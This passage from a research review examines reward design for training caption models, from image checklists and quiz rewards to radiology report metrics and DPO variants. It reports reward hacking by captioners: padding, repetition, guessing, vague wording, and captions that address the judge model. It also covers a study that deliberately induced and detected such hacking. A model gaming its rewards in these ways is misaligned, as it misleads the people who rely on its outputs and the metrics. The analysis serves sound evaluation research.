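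The third problem, which is harder to notice, is that captions can contain fewer hallucinations but become shorter and leave out more. This happened in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), where the judge was Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model. On a benchmark of caption details, the F1 score for object counts fell from 44.1 to 37.0 when the judge had a reference caption and to 31.1 when it had none.

### Checklists and quizzes

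RubiCap replaces the overall grade with a checklist for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares their captions with one by the model that is about to be trained. It looks for points on which at least three of the five agree and which the model missed or got wrong. It turns each into a pass/fail criterion, such as whether the caption mentions the words "24 CARROT CAKE" on a cake. Criteria have a weight $w_m$ of 1, 2 or 3 depending on how serious the failure was, and the reward is the weighted share that the new caption passes:

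$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m \hat{y}_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A caption that passes criteria with weights 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 gets 4/6, or 0.67.

Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as do CapRL++, ClaimDiff-RL and CuRe. Here the model writes four captions for each image, and training makes a caption more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Self-critical training uses the default caption's score as the baseline instead of the group's average.

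Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two smaller models on 50,000 images. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, RubiCap, beat its starting version in 70.8% of GPT-4.1's comparisons. GPT-5.4 graded accuracy, completeness and hallucination separately, and gave RubiCap the best marks for accuracy and hallucination, ahead of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The two models scored about the same for completeness.

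This result is the best supported of the group because people also compared the captions. Annotators saw two captions without knowing their source, and they chose RubiCap's in 70% of the comparisons that included one. Against the 72-billion-parameter model, RubiCap won 61%, counting ties as half a win. Annotators chose between the captions overall, so the results do not show how much accuracy or coverage contributed. They did notice that human captions were more precise about the number of objects.

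The checklist makes padding fairly pointless, because extra text adds no reward once the caption has passed every criterion. But the judge that applies it is a small language model that cannot see the image, and the list covers only what the starting model got wrong. If training introduces a new kind of hallucination, there may be no criterion to catch it. Replacing the judge with a 72-billion-parameter model that could see the image left the 3-billion-parameter captioner's win rate almost unchanged (68.4% instead of 68.6%), but that judge used the same lists.

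CapRL++ replaces the checklist with multiple-choice questions about the image, which a language model answers using only the caption. For example, if the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can correctly answer "What color is the frisbee?" The reward is the share of correct answers over eight draws from the image's questions, with the options shuffled each time. Larger models write the questions, and Yang and colleagues keep only those that a vision-language model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. CapRL, an earlier version for images only, appeared at ICLR 2026.

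The image captioner started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the video captioner from Qwen3-VL-4B. The results, all graded by models, show much larger gains in coverage than in accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Images, HAT | 79.3 → 80.5 | 59.3 → 73.7 |
| Videos, DREAM-1K | 89.4 → 82.3 | 33.4 → 45.4 |
| Videos, CaReBench actions | 81.5 → 70.5 | 23.9 → 40.6 |
| Videos, CaReBench objects | 80.3 → 70.6 | 29.9 → 54.8 |

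Yang and colleagues describe the lower accuracy on videos as a natural consequence of denser captions, and add that some of the details marked wrong are true but missing from the references. The reward probably contributes too, because it favours guessing. If a question about the frisbee's colour has four options and the caption doesn't mention the colour, the language model has about a one-in-four chance of picking the right answer. A guess by the captioner that is right 40% of the time improves those odds, even though it is usually wrong. In the earlier example with the ball, CIDEr-D rewarded a guess only if it was right more than half the time. The quiz also doesn't penalise false statements that no question covers.

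Hedging makes little difference. If red and orange are equally likely, writing "red or orange" gives about a 50% chance of a correct answer, and so does choosing one of them.

Padding is a bigger risk, since a longer caption answers more questions. Yang and colleagues therefore add a length reward that is constant up to 2,048 tokens and then falls to zero at 3,072. In one training run without it, more than 30% of the captions grew so long that they were cut off. Even with this reward, a caption can reach roughly 1,500 words without penalty. Huang and colleagues noticed that the earlier CapRL model often ended its captions by stating that they "should provide a pure text model with sufficient information" to answer questions. When GPT-4.1 compared captions from CapRL and RubiCap models of the same size, it preferred RubiCap's 62% of the time on one set of images and 59% on another.

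### Checking disagreements between two captions

In ClaimDiff-RL, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference caption, lists the differences between it and the captioner's version, and checks each difference against the image. Either caption, both or neither can be wrong. Leaving out something important also counts as an error.

Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the captioner's errors and $E_B$ the reference's errors, both weighted by severity, and $W$ the largest weight. There are two versions of the reward:

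$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac12 - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2WD}, \qquad R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{WD}$$

The weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Suppose there are four differences, including one severe error by the captioner and one minor omission in the reference. The relative reward is 0.45 and the actor-only reward is 0.75. If the captioner adds a true detail that the reference lacks, and the judge counts this as another minor omission in the reference, the relative reward rises to 0.53 and the actor-only reward to 0.80. The relative reward rises more because it also counts the reference's omission.

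The starting model was Qwen3-VL-32B, after fine-tuning on 2 million captions by Gemini. To measure the results, Gemini compared the trained model's captions with human ones for 160 images and counted hallucinations and missing facts. Changing the severity weights of the relative reward moved the captioner along the trade-off between them:

| Severity weights | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
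|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

No setting is best on both errors and omissions, but researchers can choose the trade-off between them. On the separate benchmark of caption details, the relative reward raised the average F1 from 69.5 to 71.5, while the actor-only reward left it almost unchanged at 69.3.

ClaimDiff-RL has the most explicit defences against evasive captions. The judge counts repetition as an error, along with vague wording where the image is clear. A program then searches for phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" and reduces the reward if they exceed a limit based on the caption's length. Allowing some hedges is sensible because some objects are hard to make out. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of a perfect one. Otherwise a caption could earn a high reward by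 avoiding claims the judge could dispute.

CuRe (Claim-Level Rubric Rewards), from Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, closes the loophole in DCScore's recall. It was designed for video. Qwen3-VL-235B splits each caption into claims, checks them against the video and matches the supported ones with claims from a reference by Gemini 3 Pro. A supported claim earns full credit if it matches the reference and half credit if it doesn't. For $C$ claims, of which $M$ match and $X$ are supported extras, and a reference of $O$ claims,

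$$p = \frac{M + \tfrac12 X}{C}, \qquad r = \frac{M + \tfrac12 e}{O + \tfrac12 e}, \qquad e = \min(X,\, O - M)$$

The reward is $0.7p + 0.3r$, with a penalty for excessive length. Gao and colleagues use the same principle, but they compute $p$ and $r$ for each category of claim and then take weighted averages.

The earlier caption states five of the reference's ten claims, and a hundred trivial additions raised its DCScore recall to 0.95. Under this formula, such additions can raise recall only to 0.60, because it counts at most five of them. Gao and colleagues say that without this cap, the captioner learned to add correct but redundant details.

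The formula can penalize a caption for adding a true detail. A caption with just those five matching claims earns a reward of 0.85 before the length penalty. Adding one true detail that Gemini left out lowers the reward to 0.80, because the new claim gets only half credit and pulls down the average. CuRe therefore retains some of CIDEr's bias against details missing from the reference, though in a milder form.

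Gao and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, fine-tuned it on Gemini's captions and then compared several rewards on DREAM-1K, where a model checks the events in each caption:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 |
| Overall grade | 36.53 | 38.35 | 37.42 |
| CuRe's precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 |
| CuRe's recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 |
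| Full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 |

Full CuRe made the captions much more accurate but lowered recall by 2.5 points. On VCapsBench, where a language model answers questions from the caption, both accuracy and coverage improved slightly. Training on FeedQuill's claim count ruined the captions, but training on recall alone did not, because CuRe rewards only claims that the video supports.

These precision figures are not comparable with the far higher ones for CapRL++ on the same benchmark, because Yang and colleagues replaced the benchmark's references with more detailed ones written by Gemini and matched events more leniently.

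### What happened to n-gram scores

None of these papers includes CIDEr in the main results for its trained captioners. Ye and colleagues use it only to compare its scores with human ratings. So it is unclear whether CIDEr rose or fell as the captions improved.

RubiCap comes closest, with results for ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU-4. Huang and colleagues also trained a captioner with ROUGE-L as the reward. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images with human reference captions, the results were:

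| Reward | Preferred to starting model | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.18 | 8.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 59.6% | 24.71 | 9.47 |
| RubiCap | 70.8% | 23.73 | 7.53 |

The captions that GPT-4.1 chose most often were not those with the most word overlap, and RubiCap's BLEU-4 even fell slightly. The contrast was sharper for the 2-billion-parameter model on images with reference captions written by GPT-4V. Training on ROUGE-L raised that score from 26.96 to 28.06, but GPT-4.1 chose the resulting captions over the starting model's only 40.8% of the time. By this measure, the training made the captions worse, much as self-critical training on CIDEr increased hallucination in some older captioners.

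### When the judge is also a model

Every reward in this group depends on the judgement of a model that can itself hallucinate. For *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. Random mistakes largely average out over thousands of captions, but training tends to exploit systematic ones.

In that study, Gemini wrote the captions for fine-tuning and the references for the reward, judged the captions during training, and counted the errors in the final test. An error that Gemini reliably misses would go unpenalized in training and uncounted in the results. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore repeated the count with GPT-5.2. The two models' counts had a correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. The paper takes this as evidence that its conclusions don't depend on one judge, but 0.33 is weak support for the figures on omissions.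 The counts also depend on whether the judge sees the human caption. In the same model's output, Gemini found 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the human caption and 0.97 without it.

Judges are also biased in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to favour their own captions, with or without references, and that some related models favour one another's. This could affect CuRe, whose captioner and claim-checking model are both from the Qwen3-VL family. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' neglect of the image to giving too much weight to how informative an answer is. A reward meant to encourage coverage could make that problem worse.

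Breaking the judgement into criteria does not remove these biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately made judges favour certain words or self-praise. On both text-only datasets, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one levelled off or fell. Some other biases, such as one towards a particular format, did not have this effect on every dataset.

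Using several judges reduces the effect of any one model's preferences, as the study of preference bias found. RubiCap also came first in blind rankings by GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of these models had applied its reward, though GPT-5 supplied some of the captions used to write the checklists. A majority can still be wrong when models share the same language habits. If three of RubiCap's five models mention a fork beside a plate of food when there isn't one, the checklist may require the captioner to mention it too.

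## Preference training for alt text and medical images

Most of these experiments used everyday photographs, where an invented object does little harm. Errors matter more in alt text and medical reports, because a blind reader usually cannot check a description against the picture and a doctor may act on a report. Overlap scores are still common in both fields. *CogRad* (2026), for example, evaluates computer-written radiology reports with BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr and calls these metrics standard.

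### Alt text for social media

Alt text is the description that screen-reading software reads aloud in place of a picture. It should be short and fit the text around the picture. In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B to write alt text for Twitter and Pinterest posts. The model receives both the image and the post's text, so it can use a name that appears only in the text.

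The post can also mislead a model. One Pinterest image combines a sunrise at the Washington Monument with the arched ceiling of a metro station. The post lists sights in Washington, including the Lincoln Memorial, which isn't in the picture. A larger model without this training described the ceiling as part of the memorial.

Few people write alt text. Fu and colleagues searched more than 22 million Pinterest posts to find about 150,000 that had it, and added an existing Twitter collection. After filtering, they had 202,000 examples for ordinary fine-tuning and about 18,000 preference pairs. The better text in each pair is the user's own, with its grammar corrected by Gemini. Gemini also wrote the worse text, after being shown the user's version and asked for a "suboptimal" one. Because the two texts have different writers, a model may learn to tell them apart by style.

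MCM-DPO varies the image and the post as well as the alt text. Let $r(v,c,y)$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio for alt text $y$, given image $v$ and post $c$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{S} w_S \log\sigma\big(r(v,c,y) - r(v_S,c_S,y_S)\big)$$

where $S$ runs over the seven ways of replacing one, two or all three parts with a worse version. Replacing only the alt text gives ordinary DPO, with a weight of 1. Replacing only the image or only the post has a weight of 0.5, and each of the four combinations has 0.2. The worse image is a noisy copy of the original, and the worse post comes from another example. In six of the seven terms the two sides have different inputs, so $Z$ does not cancel, which was the objection to mDPO's image loss.

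| LLaVA-1.6-7B | CIDEr, Pinterest | METEOR, Pinterest | CIDEr, Twitter | METEOR, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2 | 31.5 | 49.9 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.3 | 41.1 | 144.6 | 33.3 |
| Then DPO | 157.7 | 40.8 | 146.3 | 36.3 |
| Or mDPO | 183.9 | 41.4 | 153.2 | 35.8 |
| Or MCM-DPO | 208.0 | 40.6 | 158.7 | 36.6 |

On Pinterest, MCM-DPO doubled the fine-tuned model's CIDEr score but slightly lowered its METEOR score. Since METEOR favours recall, the new alt text probably contains fewer surplus words rather than more words from the reference. Training on these pairs would also be expected to raise CIDEr, because users wrote both the preferred texts in training and the references in the test.

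People preferred MCM-DPO's alt text in 39% of comparisons and plain DPO's in 10%. The paper does not describe the raters or give the number of comparisons, so this result is modest support for the method.

Fu and colleagues measured hallucination in a separate model, trained on RLHF-V's pairs without posts. The share of its AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell from 48.6% to 38.9% with DPO and to 27.9% with MCM-DPO, while coverage stayed at about 61%. This is a good result, since many other methods lost coverage. But they reported no CIDEr score for this model and no count of invented details for the alt-text model, so we can't tell from the study whether CIDEr and hallucination change together.

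It also has no reported test with blind or low-vision readers. In the DiCO study, people who could see the images judged how helpful the captions would be to such readers. Neither study shows how much detail blind readers would give up for greater accuracy. Blind readers usually can't check the image for invented objects as sighted readers easily can, which strengthens the case for leaving out doubtful objects. But they can't recover a missing detail from the image either, so only tests with blind readers could settle the right balance.

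### Nine kinds of DPO on medical models

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares nine versions of DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. In five versions, the two examples in each preference pair differ only in the answer. For two of these, GPT-4o creates the worse answer by adding errors to a correct one, and for two others, the model writes the worse answer after being shown a noisy image. The fifth, IRPO, samples 20 answers from the model and uses the one with the highest ROUGE-L, an overlap score, as the better answer and the one with the lowest as the worse. In two other versions the examples differ only in the image, and in the last two, mDPO and MMedPO, they differ in both.

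All versions, and a control model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, started from the same 10,000 training examples. The models were tested on answering questions about medical images, captioning 164 images from a medical exam collection, and writing reports on 1,031 chest X-rays. For captions and reports, GPT-4o split the reference into single statements and checked whether the model's text supported or contradicted each one. This method does not penalize invented findings that contradict nothing in the reference.

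The table gives results for LLaVA-Med, in percent. "Complete" measures how much of the reference the text supports.

| | Questions, correct | Captions, complete | Captions, contradicted | Reports, complete | Reports, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| DPO, errors by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
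| DPO, noisy images | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| IRPO, ranked by ROUGE-L | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

All nine versions of DPO improved accuracy on the questions, but only three beat supervised fine-tuning on LLaVA-Med and only four on HuatuoGPT-Vision. As with RLHF-V on everyday photographs, much of the gain may therefore come from extra training rather than from preferences.

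DPO improved captions more than reports. Training LLaVA-Med on preference pairs with noisy images halved the contradictions in its captions but made the captions slightly less complete. The same method made its reports less complete without reducing contradictions. Ranking by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference, produced the most complete reports of any version, but with about as many contradictions as before. HuatuoGPT-Vision's contradictions fell slightly with IRPO, from 23.1% to 21.6%.

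A physician and a medical student then checked 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They looked for misunderstandings of the image serious enough to affect a diagnosis.

| | Captions with a severe error | Reports with a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| DPO, errors by GPT-4o | 50.0% | 57.5% |
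| MMedPO | 67.5% | 60.0% |

This is better evidence for DPO than the question scores. Even with 40 captions each, the gap between 50% and 85% is too large to attribute to chance. But minor errors in captions rose from 7.5% to 30% with the same method, and only 20% of captions were free of misunderstandings. Some of the improvement in reports may come from vaguer wording. The number of reports that named a body part too broadly, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe", rose from 9 to 22, though supervised fine-tuning raised it to 24.

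Kim and colleagues also built pairs around the errors they had seen. They used GPT-4o to change a single detail in the text, such as "right" to "left", and searched for an image that differed in the same way. Training on 10,000 such examples raised accuracy on the questions to 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions. Contrasting the images as well as the text did not improve accuracy further. They tested this method only on questions, so it may not work for written reports.

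### When one word reverses a finding

Radiology reports are mostly short statements that something is present or absent. Suppose the reference is "The heart is normal in size and there is no pleural effusion". A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. One computer-written report changes "no" to "a", while another accurately paraphrases the reference.

| Report | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr, simplified |
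|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size and there is a pleural effusion | no | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Cardiac size is normal without pleural effusion | yes | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

ROUGE-L here is the F1 score for the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. The CIDEr column gives all n-grams equal weight and omits the length penalty. With real rarity weights, "no" as a single word would have a weight near zero, because most radiology reports contain it.

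Clinical measures compare findings instead. RadGraph F1 uses a trained program to extract clinical terms and the relations between them from both reports. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) computes it as the average of the F1 scores for terms and relations. GREEN, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, has a language model list the matched findings and the clinically significant errors:

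$$\mathrm{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

In the example, the false report has one matched finding and one error, so it scores 0.5, while the paraphrase scores 1. Neither measure uses the image, and CIDEr doesn't either.

### Agreement with radiologists

The main test of these measures is ReXVal, which *ReEvalMed* (2025) describes as 50 reference reports with four candidates each. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. Ostmeier and colleagues compared several scores with the total error counts. In *CRIMSON* (2026), Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues used only the clinically significant errors and analysed the four sets of candidates separately. They also wrote 30 test cases in which a score has to rank reports as three chest radiologists did. Their measure, CRIMSON, weights each finding by its urgency, so it penalises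 missing a collapsed lung far more than missing a harmless sign of age.

| Score | Kendall's τ, all errors | Kendall's τ, significant errors (four sets) | Test cases passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 2 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 5 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 10 |
| CRIMSON | – | 0.61 to 0.71 | 30 |

In the first two columns, ROUGE-L agrees with radiologists about as well as RadGraph F1 does, and GREEN's lead over both is small. BLEU is clearly weaker, but these columns don't show that overlap scores are always worse than clinical ones. The test cases separate the scores more sharply, but Baharoon and colleagues designed them around CRIMSON's principles, so its perfect result is unsurprising. GREEN and RadGraph F1 also failed most of the test cases.

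Neither study tested CIDEr, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *RadSEM*. They made five versions of each of 2,448 real reports. The first changed only the wording, the next three turned one, two or all abnormal findings into normal ones, and the last reversed every finding. A good score should fall at each step. CIDEr had the lowest rank correlation with the intended order of all the scores they tested, at 0.27, compared with 0.35 for ROUGE-L, 0.53 for GREEN and 0.56 for BLEU on single words. It put all five versions in the right order for only 4.9% of reports. Part of the reason is that reversing every finding brings back words from the reference, which can raise the overlap even though this version is the most wrong.

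Yang and colleagues' own measure, RadSEM, reached 0.96, but it works on the same single findings that they edited, and GPT-5 both wrote the altered reports and runs the measure. CIDEr's poor result is more convincing because it follows from the metric's formula.

The two kinds of test probably give different results because reports on different patients differ in many findings, so shared phrasing is a fair sign of shared findings. But when someone edits a report to reverse a finding, most of the phrasing stays the same. CIDEr behaved similarly on everyday photographs, where it tracked hallucination across captioners of different ability but stopped tracking it after training had raised the score itself.

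### Training on a clinical score

Researchers can also use a clinical score to choose the preferred report in each pair. Hein, Chen and colleagues (*CheXalign*, 2024) had the chest X-ray model CheXagent write four reports per case, scored them against the radiologist's report with GREEN, and trained on the best and worst with DPO. When they also used GREEN to choose the training settings, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition.

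GREEN's formula can reward repetition. A report with three matched findings and two errors scores 0.6, but if it repeats the three correct findings and the language model counts them again, it scores 0.75. Repeating correct objects lowers CHAIRi in the same way. Hein and colleagues therefore adjusted the score when a report was longer than the reference, dividing GREEN by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's. Choosing the settings by this corrected score reduced the average report length to 69 words.

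Hein and colleagues used CheXbert, which compares 14 labels such as pneumonia and fracture, as an independent check. CheXagent's average score rose from 47.9 to 51.4 with pairs ranked by the clinical score GREEN, and to 53.7 with pairs ranked by BERTScore, which has no medical knowledge built in. For the newer CheXagent-2, GREEN gave a small gain and BERTScore none. A clinical score is therefore not always better for ranking training pairs. A radiologist examined only three cases in detail, so the effect on patients' reports remains uncertain.

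### Removing invented earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, so models trained on their reports produce lines such as "as seen on prior CT" even when they have no earlier scan. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to stop this. GPT-4 edited 19,806 radiologists' reports to remove the comparisons, turning "Consolidation has worsened" into "Consolidation is present". In each training pair, the edited report was preferred over the radiologist's original.

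They tried three values of $\gamma$, the weight in the loss on lines unrelated to earlier scans. With $\gamma = 1$ the loss is ordinary DPO, and with $\gamma = 0$ those lines have no effect on it. They also trained a control model with supervised fine-tuning on the edited reports.

| | Lines about earlier scans, per report | BLEU-1 | RadGraph F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
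| Before training | 1.34 | 0.239 | 0.201 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.306 | 0.260 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.203 | 0.194 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 70% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised BLEU but barely reduced mentions of invented earlier scans, while DPO removed most of them but lowered BLEU. Choosing between the models by BLEU would therefore have meant picking one that still invents earlier scans. More than half of the BLEU drop for $\gamma = 1$ occurred because the references also mention earlier scans. With edited references, the gap to the starting model shrank from 0.036 to 0.014. DiCO's low CIDEr on everyday photographs was similarly misleading.

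The last column comes from a radiologist or radiology resident, who checked 33 cases without knowing which model had written each report. DPO did not reduce major errors overall. The increase to 85% with $\gamma = 0.5$ is large enough to be a concern, but with so few cases it is only borderline evidence of harm. RLHF-V also reduced invented objects far more than errors in general. The remaining errors are more serious in radiology, because the experts counted only those likely to affect a patient's treatment.
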